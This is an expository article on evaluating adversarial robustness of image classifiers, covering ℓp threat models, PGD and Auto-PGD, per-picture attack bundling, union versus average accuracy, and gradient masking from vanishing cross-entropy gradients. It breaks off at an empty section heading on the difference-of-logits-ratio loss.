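# Aggregate adversarial attacks and unions of threat models in robustness evaluation

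## Threat models, robust accuracy and projected gradient descent

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers attack their own classifiers mainly to measure robustness, usually as the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the attack. An aggregate attack runs several attacks on the same classifier and counts a picture as robust only if the classifier gets it right after every one. Some evaluators combine several search algorithms that all look for the same kind of change, which gives a better estimate of robustness to that kind of change. Others combine several kinds of change, which measures robustness to all of them together. A classifier's score on this second measure is never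 higher than its score against any one of those kinds of change.

### What the attacker may change

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the figures below, contains 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture is a list of 3,072 numbers (coordinates), which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is a changed picture x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, even though the change δ is too small to alter what the picture shows.

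The threat model, which some papers call the perturbation model, is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) choose the set so that the true label should stay the same for every picture the attacker can produce. The set need not be defined by distance. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also allowed an attacker to rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Far more often, the set contains every change δ whose size is at most a radius ε, with size measured in one of four ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ0 measure, which is called a norm only by convention, counts the coordinates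 that changed.

Take a patch of four grey pixels, each with brightness 0.5, and three ways of brightening it by the same total amount:

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4 |
| +0.08, +0.08, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 2 |
| +0.16, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

An ℓ1 limit of 0.16 allows all three changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows only the faint haze in the top row, and an ℓ2 limit of 0.12 allows the changes in the top two rows. An ℓ0 limit of 1 allows only the single altered pixel in the bottom row, and would still allow it if the attacker turned that pixel fully white.

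*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) lists the usual radii on CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ radius is a fraction of 255 because computers store each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, and the attacker may change each value by up to eight levels, or about 0.031. The three radii define sets of different shapes, none of which contains another. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 96, far outside both of the other limits. Changing one coordinate by 0.5 is within the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit about sixteen times over. Changing twelve coordinates from 0 to 1 is within the ℓ1 limit but has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the whole picture has an ℓ1 size of about 28, which exceeds the ℓ1 limit.

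An ℓ0 perturbation that changes at most twelve coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of at most 12, because no coordinate can move by more than 1. This is why Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, treat an ℓ1 attacker as strictly stronger than an ℓ0 attacker with the same radius.

These radii are conventions, but sensible choices have an upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

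### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. For ℓp threat models, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means no known method solves it in a manageable time as the problem grows. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right.

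Suppose that a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test pictures right, and that an attack then finds adversarial examples for 350 of those 850. The evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 50%. Anyone can confirm the 350 failures by running the classifier on the changed pictures. For each of the other 500, the attack found no adversarial example, either because none exists or because the search missed it. The true robust accuracy could therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 50%, so the reported figure is an upper bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one method that works but a defender has to show that no method can.

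Certified methods prove that no allowed change to a given picture can succeed, so they give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave them out of the leaderboard because these bounds are often far below the true value. The leaderboard's figures come from AutoAttack, an aggregate attack made of four algorithms. Using those figures, Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers defended against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 average 87.49% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 53.44% under attack. The most robust classifier reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively. All the figures under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

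### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard single attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient g with respect to the picture, and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. (The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.) Each iteration consists of a step and a projection.

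The step should raise the loss as much as possible for its size. If the loss were a straight slope, a step v would raise it by the inner product of v and g, so the attacker looks for the v that maximises this product among all steps of size at most α. The answer depends on the norm:

- Under ℓ∞ every coordinate may move by α regardless of the others, so each moves by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign: v = α · sign(g).
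- Under ℓ2 the best step points along the gradient itself, rescaled to length α: v = α · g / ‖g‖₂.
- Under ℓ1 the whole step goes into the one coordinate with the largest gradient.

The ℓ1 rule is correct but too slow in practice, because it changes only one coordinate per iteration in an image with 3,072. Tramèr and Boneh moved every coordinate whose gradient magnitude is above a chosen percentile, and Maini and colleagues moved the top k, with k drawn at random between 5 and 20. Croce and Hein later gave a partial justification for moving several coordinates at once. A colour value can change by at most 1, so a single coordinate cannot use up an ℓ1 budget of 12. When the pixel range is taken into account, the steepest step moves the coordinate with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. For a randomly drawn image, this step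 changes more than 2ε coordinates on average, which is more than 24 at the usual radius of ε = 12.

When a step leaves the allowed set, the projection replaces the picture with the nearest allowed one. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each coordinate's change to the interval from −ε to ε. Under ℓ2, the attacker shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. Under ℓ1, the attacker subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every coordinate's change, stopping at zero. For example, with a radius of 0.6, the change (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0). Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the norm ball and then clipped to the pixel range, but Croce and Hein showed that this leaves part of the budget unused and keeps the search from reaching part of the allowed set. Projecting exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range takes essentially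 the same computing time.

Two ℓ∞ steps on a made-up classifier with three inputs illustrate the procedure. The classifier's loss is L = 2z₁ − z₃ − 5(z₂ − 0.97)² − 1, and it is wrong whenever L is above zero. The gradient is (2, −10(z₂ − 0.97), −1). The original input is (0.50, 0.95, 0.20), the radius is 0.10 and the step size is 0.06. The radius and the pixel range limit the coordinates to 0.40–0.60, 0.85–1.00 and 0.10–0.30.

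| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.2020 |
| Gradient there | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | |
| After the first step | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.14 | |
| After projection | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.14 | −0.0245 |
| Gradient there | 2 | −0.3 | −1 | |
| After the second step | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.08 | |
| After projection | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.0955 |

The first iteration brings the classifier close to an error, and the second produces an adversarial example. An evaluator who stopped after one iteration would have counted this input as robust.

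The middle coordinate also shows a weakness of the method. The coordinate's best value is 0.97, but a step of 0.06 keeps moving it back and forth between 0.94 and 1.00. This does no harm here, but in a real network it can stall the search. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) names the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as the two reasons why PGD can badly overestimate robustness. The paper's Auto-PGD (APGD) sets its own step size.

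A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack's search effort, even though its true robust accuracy at a given radius is fixed. Mądry and colleagues attacked one ℓ∞-defended CIFAR-10 network several times at radius 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single full-size step, to 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and to 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps.

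Attackers also restart PGD from several random points inside the allowed set, because the loss can have many peaks and a single run may get stuck on a low one. A picture then counts as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better peaks than PGD does. Going from one start to twenty still lowered their network's accuracy under attack from 91.8% to 89.3% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Maini and colleagues saw larger drops, of 5 to 10%, from using up to ten restarts when they attacked their own networks with a broad set of algorithms.

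### Adversarial training and gradient masking

PGD is also the core of the most studied defence, adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem: find the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss an attacker can reach within the threat model. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures and updates the weights on the adversarial versions. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's team used seven steps of size 2/255 at radius 8/255. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, including adversarial training, and found no sign that it owed its results to a failure of the attack.

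Seven of the other eight owed their results to such a failure, called gradient masking, in which the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way and PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The scale of a classifier's scores can cause masking. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but the probability of the winning class rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in nearly this condition, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better. Training can also produce masking. Tramèr and Boneh traced a case on MNIST to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ1 attacker could succeed by raising a few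 of them past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero and doesn't reveal this attack. A common sign of masking is that a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, does better than a white-box attack, which also uses its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) documents the problem in a recent defence, whose loss surface was so jagged that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed.

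### Two gaps in a single PGD evaluation

PGD can miss adversarial examples inside the threat model, so an evaluation that uses it alone can overestimate robustness. Maini and colleagues measured an extreme case on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under ℓ1 perturbations of radius 10, the network's accuracy was 61.8% against PGD but 5.3% against the Pointwise Attack, a black-box method. Running both attacks and keeping the worse result for each image brings the estimate closer to the true robust accuracy. AutoAttack standardizes this approach.

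Even a perfect search for adversarial examples covers only the changes that the threat model allows. The CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 50.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.03, but 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks of radius 12. The ℓ1 result doesn't make the ℓ∞ figure a worse estimate of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. To measure accuracy against an attacker who may choose either kind of change for each picture, an evaluator has to run both kinds of attack and report the union accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under all of them.

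## Combining several attacks by the worst result on each input

Suppose a classifier labels two test pictures correctly. One attack fools it on the first picture but not the second, and another attack fools it on the second but not the first. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can run both lowers it to 0%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, used this example to argue that evaluators should combine attacks picture by picture, a method he called attack bundling. Every aggregate attack combines results this way.

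### The rule as a formula

Write a(x) for the picture that attack a makes from the original picture x. Let c(z) be 1 if the classifier labels picture z correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For a test set of N pictures, the combined accuracy is

(1/N) · Σₓ minₐ c(a(x)),

where the sum runs over the pictures and the minimum over the attacks. The minimum is 1 if the classifier is right on every attacked version of x, and 0 if it is wrong on even one. The list of attacks includes the "attack" that changes nothing, so a picture that the classifier got wrong from the start scores 0.

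Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend this formula and warn against averaging first, which means calculating accuracy under each attack and reporting the lowest. That figure describes an attacker who must use one algorithm on the whole test set, and it can be far too high for an attacker who can switch algorithms between inputs. In Goodfellow's extreme case, there are as many attacks as pictures, and each attack fools the classifier on a different picture. With 100 of each, accuracy is 99% under every attack, but the combined accuracy is zero.

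Adding an attack can never raise the combined accuracy. Each picture's score is its minimum over all the attacks, so a score of 0 stays at 0 and a score of 1 either stays at 1 or drops to 0. A weak attack wastes computing time but can't make the estimate worse.

The combined result is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if every perturbed image lies inside the threat model. Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, with no limit on its size. Tramèr and Boneh ran several of these attacks and discarded any result that fell outside the allowed radius.

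The rule also assumes that the classifier gives the same answer whenever it sees the same picture, which isn't true of defences that add randomness. Suppose such a classifier errs on a picture 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. Four attacks give it four chances to err, so the rule would count the picture as a failure with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. An attacker who then submitted the "successful" version would still fail nine times out of ten. Goodfellow proposes judging each attacked picture by its average result over several passes through the classifier. When Croce and Hein tested randomized defences with AutoAttack, they similarly ran the evaluation five times and scored each picture by the attack that did best on average.

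### How far the combined accuracy can fall

Papers often report one accuracy per attack, which limits the combined accuracy but doesn't determine it. Let C be the accuracy before any attack and A₁, …, Aₖ the accuracies under k attacks. An attack breaks an image if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so attack i breaks a fraction C − Aᵢ of the test set.

The pictures that at least one attack breaks include all those that the most successful attack breaks, so the combined accuracy is at most the smallest of the Aᵢ. The largest possible loss occurs when no two attacks break the same picture. The separate losses then add up, and the combined accuracy is C − Σ(C − Aᵢ), which simplifies to ΣAᵢ − (k − 1)C. Since an accuracy can't be negative, the full statement is

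max(0, ΣAᵢ − (k − 1)C) ≤ combined accuracy ≤ min(A₁, …, Aₖ).

Take an invented test of 1,000 pictures. The classifier gets 850 right before any attack, and 600, 620 and 700 right under three attacks. The attacks therefore break 250, 230 and 150 pictures. The upper limit is 600 and the lower limit is 600 + 620 + 700 − 2 × 850 = 220. Where the result falls between them depends on how much the three sets of broken pictures overlap:

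| Overlap of the broken pictures | Broken by at least one attack | Still correct |
|---|---|---|
| The first attack's 250 include all the others | 250 | 600 |
| Each attack breaks pictures independently of the others | about 490 | about 360 |
| No picture falls to more than one attack | 630 | 220 |

When attacks work in nearly the same way, the combined accuracy falls near the top of its possible range. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method, which differ in little more than PGD's random starting point. Running both is less informative than running one of them alongside a different kind of attack. Even fairly different attacks overlap heavily in practice, and Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the accuracies that Croce and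 Hein measured under AutoAttack's four algorithms would allow any combined accuracy from 0 to 44.28%, and the actual value was 44.04%. A likely reason is that a classifier gets some images right only narrowly, and almost any competent attack will succeed on those.

The overlap isn't always so large. Croce and Hein found that different attacks can leave the same network with similar accuracies while succeeding on different pictures. An evaluator can't see this from the accuracies alone and needs to know which pictures each attack succeeded on.

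### A better estimate or a harder test

If all the attacks search the same threat model, the true robust accuracy is fixed, and each added attack can only bring the estimate closer to it. Adding another threat model can lower the true robust accuracy itself.

The invented classifier illustrates both. Suppose its true robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes is 560 pictures out of 1,000, though the evaluator doesn't know this. The first two attacks, both ℓ∞ algorithms, leave 600 and 620 pictures correct separately and 575 together. Adding the second algorithm therefore found 25 more pictures that had never been robust to ℓ∞ changes, which reduced the overestimate from 40 pictures to 15. No further ℓ∞ algorithm could bring the estimate below 560.

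The third attack uses ℓ1 changes. It leaves 700 pictures correct by itself, and the three attacks together leave 480, which is 95 fewer than the first two left. At most 15 of those 95 pictures fail under an allowed ℓ∞ change that the ℓ∞ attacks missed. The other 80 or more resist every allowed ℓ∞ change but fail under an ℓ1 change. The figure of 480 is an upper bound on the union accuracy.

Evaluators can sometimes check how close an estimate is to the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained to have a provable lower bound on its robust accuracy under ℓ∞ changes. That bound is 93.32%. The paper that introduced the network had reported 96.38% under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. The true value therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so further attacks within the same threat model can lower the estimate by at most 0.64 points, though attacks from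 other threat models could lower it by more.

Robustness to a union of threat models can be measured with separate attacks on each one, because an image is robust to the union exactly when it is robust to every set in it. Maini and colleagues point out that taking the worst result of several separate PGD runs gives the worst perturbation in the union only if each run solves its own problem exactly. Real runs don't, so measured union accuracy is also an upper bound on the true value. It is too high whenever an image has an adversarial example in one of the sets but none of the attacks finds one.

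Adding an attack that uses a different norm expands the threat model only if the attack can make changes that the old threat model forbids. For example, an ℓ0 attack that changes at most 12 coordinates stays within the ℓ1 limit of 12, as the previous section explained. Adding it to a set of ℓ1 attacks with that radius improves the search but leaves the threat model unchanged.

The distinction also determines whether an attack has broken a defence. Carlini and colleagues imagine a paper that claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5. An attacker who fools the classifier with ℓ∞ changes below 0.1 has learned something about its practical value, but has broken the defence only if those changes also satisfy the ℓ2 limit. Similarly, a classifier that scores 48% against several norms isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 57.5% against ℓ∞ alone. In the invented example, both scores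 belong to the same classifier. Carlini and colleagues recommend picture-by-picture scoring partly because it lets researchers rank two defences by one number instead of arguing about which did better against which attack, but the ranking is meaningful only if both defences faced the same threat model.

### Average and worst-case error

Combining threat models by the worst result isn't the only option. Tramèr and Boneh define two error rates for a classifier f and several sets of allowed changes S₁, …, Sₙ. Let R(f; S) be the share of pictures for which some change in S makes the classifier wrong. The average error is

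(1/n) · [R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ)],

and the worst-case error is R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ), which is 1 minus the union accuracy. The worst-case error is at least as large as the error on any one of the sets, so it is never smaller than their average.

The two can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose that two classifiers face perfect ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on the same ten pictures:

| | Correct under ℓ∞ | Correct under ℓ1 | Average error | Worst-case error |
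|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | pictures 1–8 | pictures 4–10 | 25% | 50% |
| Classifier B | pictures 1–6 | pictures 1–6 | 40% | 40% |

Classifier A does better than B against each kind of change separately, with 8 and 7 pictures correct against B's 6 and 6. But A resists both kinds on only 5 pictures, while B resists both on 6, so an attacker who chooses the kind of change for each picture does more damage to A. Reporting only the lower of each classifier's two accuracies would hide this, because A's 70% still beats B's 60%.

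Tramèr and Boneh trained one MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes and another against ℓ2 changes, then tested both with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2-trained network had higher average accuracy (46.7% versus 38.2%) but lower union accuracy (0.4% versus 6.8%).

With two threat models, the gap between average accuracy and union accuracy is half the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under exactly one of the two kinds of change. Each of these pictures counts half toward the average and not at all toward the union, while a picture classified correctly under both kinds counts fully toward each measure. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. Its average accuracy was 64.1% and its union accuracy was 61.1%, so it was robust to only one kind of change on about 6% of the pictures. They concluded from gaps like this that, on most pictures, their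 best networks were robust either to all the tested kinds of change or to none.

Some benchmarks use "worst case" for a third quantity. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including colour shifts and small distortions of shape. For each of the 180 attacks, they divided the classifier's accuracy by that of a small network trained against that attack. They ranked the classifiers by the average of these ratios and, separately, by the minimum. The highest average was 67.76, where 100 means matching the specialised network, and the highest minimum was 3.30. The top three classifiers by minimum came fourth, fifth and sixth by average. Dai and colleagues average over pictures before they look for the worst attack, so their worst case describes an attacker who picks one attack for the whole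 test set. An attacker who picks one for each picture could lower accuracy further.

The right measure depends on who or what chooses the changes. Average error fits cases where the kind of change is random and independent of the picture, and Dai and colleagues note that a designer who knows how often each kind occurs can weight the average to match. Tramèr and Boneh report average error because it shows most clearly what a classifier gives up on one kind of change to gain on another. They still consider worst-case error the more natural measure for security, and *Position* (2024) agrees for security-critical uses, since an attacker is likely to keep exploiting any weakness. The choice of measure can change the result substantially. On ten classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, *Auto-ART* (2026) puts the average over several norms 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ figure, and the worst case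 23.5 points below it.

Worst-case error assumes a very capable attacker, who can try every attack on a picture and submit only the one that works. Goodfellow acknowledges that some attackers can't do this. An online service may ban an account that seems to be testing attacks, and an attacker who sees the picture only at the last moment may have time for just one. Someone with a copy of the classifier can avoid the ban by testing in private, but still faces the time limit. Worst-case error is the safer choice for an evaluation meant to cover attackers with full access to the model.

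### Running the attacks in sequence

An evaluator who wants only the combined accuracy can run each attack on just the pictures that no earlier attack has broken. Once an attack breaks a picture, that picture scores 0 and no later result can change that. As long as each attack treats each picture separately, the final score is the same as if every attack had run on the whole test set. Goodfellow similarly advises an attacker with limited computing power to stop working on a picture as soon as it yields an adversarial example.

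In the invented test of 1,000 pictures, the evaluator can skip the 150 that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Running three attacks on each of the other 850 takes 2,550 runs. Fewer are needed if each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones. The first attack leaves 600 pictures, and if the attacks break pictures independently, the second leaves about 438. The total is then 850 + 600 + 438 = 1,888 runs, about a quarter fewer. The reduction grows as the classifier gets weaker, and if the first attack breaks every picture, the others never run.

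The order of the attacks doesn't affect the score, but it does affect the total number of queries. Suppose that one attack uses 10 queries per picture and leaves 700 of the 850 correct, while another uses 1,000 and leaves 600. Running the 10-query attack first, then the other on the remaining 700 pictures, takes 850 × 10 + 700 × 1,000 = 708,500 queries. The reverse order takes 856,000, even though the 1,000-query attack breaks more pictures. With two attacks, the order that takes fewer queries always starts with the attack that uses fewer queries for each picture it breaks.

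The drawback is that the evaluator no longer learns how the later attacks would have done on the whole test set. Researchers need those figures to check for gradient masking by comparing black-box with white-box attacks. Putting the black-box attack last can preserve part of this check. It then succeeds only on images where the gradient attacks failed, and Carlini and colleagues advise looking for such images. If there are more than a few, the gradient attacks probably need fixing.

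The missing figures matter more with several threat models. Running ℓ∞ attacks first and then ℓ1 attacks only on the survivors gives the union accuracy and the ℓ∞ accuracy, but not the ℓ1 accuracy or the average error. To report those, the evaluator has to run the ℓ1 attacks on all 850 pictures. The evaluator can still save time by running the algorithms in sequence within each norm, and can then work out the union accuracy from the record of broken pictures.

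## Auto-PGD: projected gradient descent that sets its own step size

Running several attacks helps little if they all fail for the same reason. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network with six versions of PGD, all using the cross-entropy loss. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and 78.94% under each of the six. Even if no two versions had fooled the network on the same image, the six together would have left accuracy at 67.1%. With a different loss, one of the six lowered accuracy to 40.21% by itself. Croce and Hein therefore improved PGD before combining it with other attacks. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its own step size, and they paired it with a new loss whose gradient doesn't vanish when a network's scores are large.

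### Three weaknesses of PGD

PGD uses a fixed step size and does not adjust to the number of iterations left or to whether the loss is rising.

PGD with a fixed step size can repeatedly overshoot a peak in the loss, even when there is only one, and the choice of step size strongly affects the result. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that on classifiers of cybersecurity data, PGD with the conventional step size of 0.01 was weaker than the single-step fast gradient sign method. Larger steps made PGD stronger, but it surpassed the fast gradient sign method only at 0.05.

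Extra iterations don't make up for a badly chosen step size, so a high iteration count is poor evidence that an attack was strong. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results in the end.

An evaluator can tune the step size for each network, but the reported robustness then depends on how carefully they tuned it. Many evaluators don't tune it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 and describes this step size as consistent with common practice.

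### How APGD chooses its steps

APGD requires the user to set only the number of iterations. The attack takes large steps at first to explore the allowed set, then smaller steps around the best point it has found so far.

The first step has size 2ε. Under ℓ∞ this is the full width of the allowed set, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient lands on one of its limits, wherever it started. From the second iteration on, APGD adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. Let x⁽ᵏ⁾ be the picture after k iterations, η the step size, P the projection onto the allowed set, and s PGD's step direction for the norm in question. Each iteration computes

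z = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · s)

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 · (z − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 · (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)).

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the last movement, which damps the swings that large steps cause. If a coordinate has stayed at its upper limit, +ε, and its gradient then changes sign, plain PGD with a step of 2ε moves it to −ε, while APGD moves it to −ε/2.

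APGD stores the picture with the highest loss so far, and at certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is shorter than the one before it by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6:

| Checkpoint (iteration) | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
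|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations since the last one | 22 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Rises in the loss needed to keep the step | 17 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The bottom row of the table gives the smallest number that avoids this.
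2. The best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD didn't halve the step there.

The second condition catches cycles that the first one misses. An attack could repeat three small rises and one large drop indefinitely, which would satisfy the 75% rule without making progress. This second condition doesn't apply right after the step size is halved, so a new step size always gets at least one interval to find a better point.

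Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the best image found so far, because small steps are most useful near the most promising point. An attack that halves its step at each of the first seven checkpoints ends with a step of ε/64.

The made-up classifier with three inputs from the first section shows these rules at work. Its loss was L = 2z₁ − z₃ − 5(z₂ − 0.97)² − 1, and PGD with a step of 0.06 kept moving the middle coordinate back and forth between 0.94 and 1.00. The radius was 0.10, so APGD starts with a step of 0.20:

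| Iteration | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.2020 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0755 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0980 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0955 |

APGD finds an adversarial example in its first iteration, while PGD needed two. The middle coordinate then repeats the cycle 1.00, 0.90, 0.95. By the first checkpoint, the loss has risen in only 8 of 22 iterations, fewer than the required 17, so APGD halves the step to 0.10 and returns to the input from iteration 3. As the step keeps shrinking, the coordinate can settle closer to 0.97.

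Croce and Hein ran APGD with budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared it with their 1,000-iteration PGD runs. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget and almost always lowered robust accuracy further. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first because the exploration phase was longer, but it ended higher.

The attack library Torchattacks halves the step size when exactly 75% of the iterations in an interval raised the loss, whereas the published rule keeps it. This changes the outcome only when 75% of the interval is a whole number, as with the 16-iteration interval in the table. The library's default of 10 iterations has a larger effect, because the code then checks the step size after two iterations and after every iteration that follows, which leaves almost no time for exploration. Evaluators who report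 using APGD should therefore also report the number of iterations.

### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Better step sizes can't help if the gradient is zero. Write z₁, …, z_K for the scores that a classifier gives to its K classes (usually called logits), and p₁, …, p_K for the resulting probabilities. If y is the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the picture is

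(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. As the classifier becomes more confident, p_y approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, so every term shrinks. Small values alone wouldn't harm an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. The trouble starts when the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

Take four classes with scores (5, 3, 2, 1), where the first class is correct. A computer working in 32-bit arithmetic obtains the following values for these scores and for the same scores times 10 and times 100:

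| | (5, 3, 2, 1) | Times 10 | Times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, as stored | 0.831 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the correct class's gradient | −0.169 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on the runner-up's gradient | 0.112 | 0.000000002 | 0 |

When the original scores are multiplied by ten, the correct class has a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 1, so the first term of the gradient becomes zero. The attack can still look for changes that raise the other classes' scores, but not for changes that lower the correct class's score. When the original scores are multiplied by a hundred, even the runner-up's probability, about 10⁻⁸⁷, is too small to store. The whole gradient is then zero, so the attack leaves the picture unchanged.

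Dividing the scores made PGD work much better on the network in the opening example, a defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test pictures at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, dividing the scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original scores, almost every coordinate of the gradient was exactly zero, and changing the step size didn't help. On the full test set, using the original scores and cross-entropy, APGD and all six versions of PGD left the network with the same robust accuracy, 78.94%.

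Undefended networks can also have this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained to recognise marks on ballot papers.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

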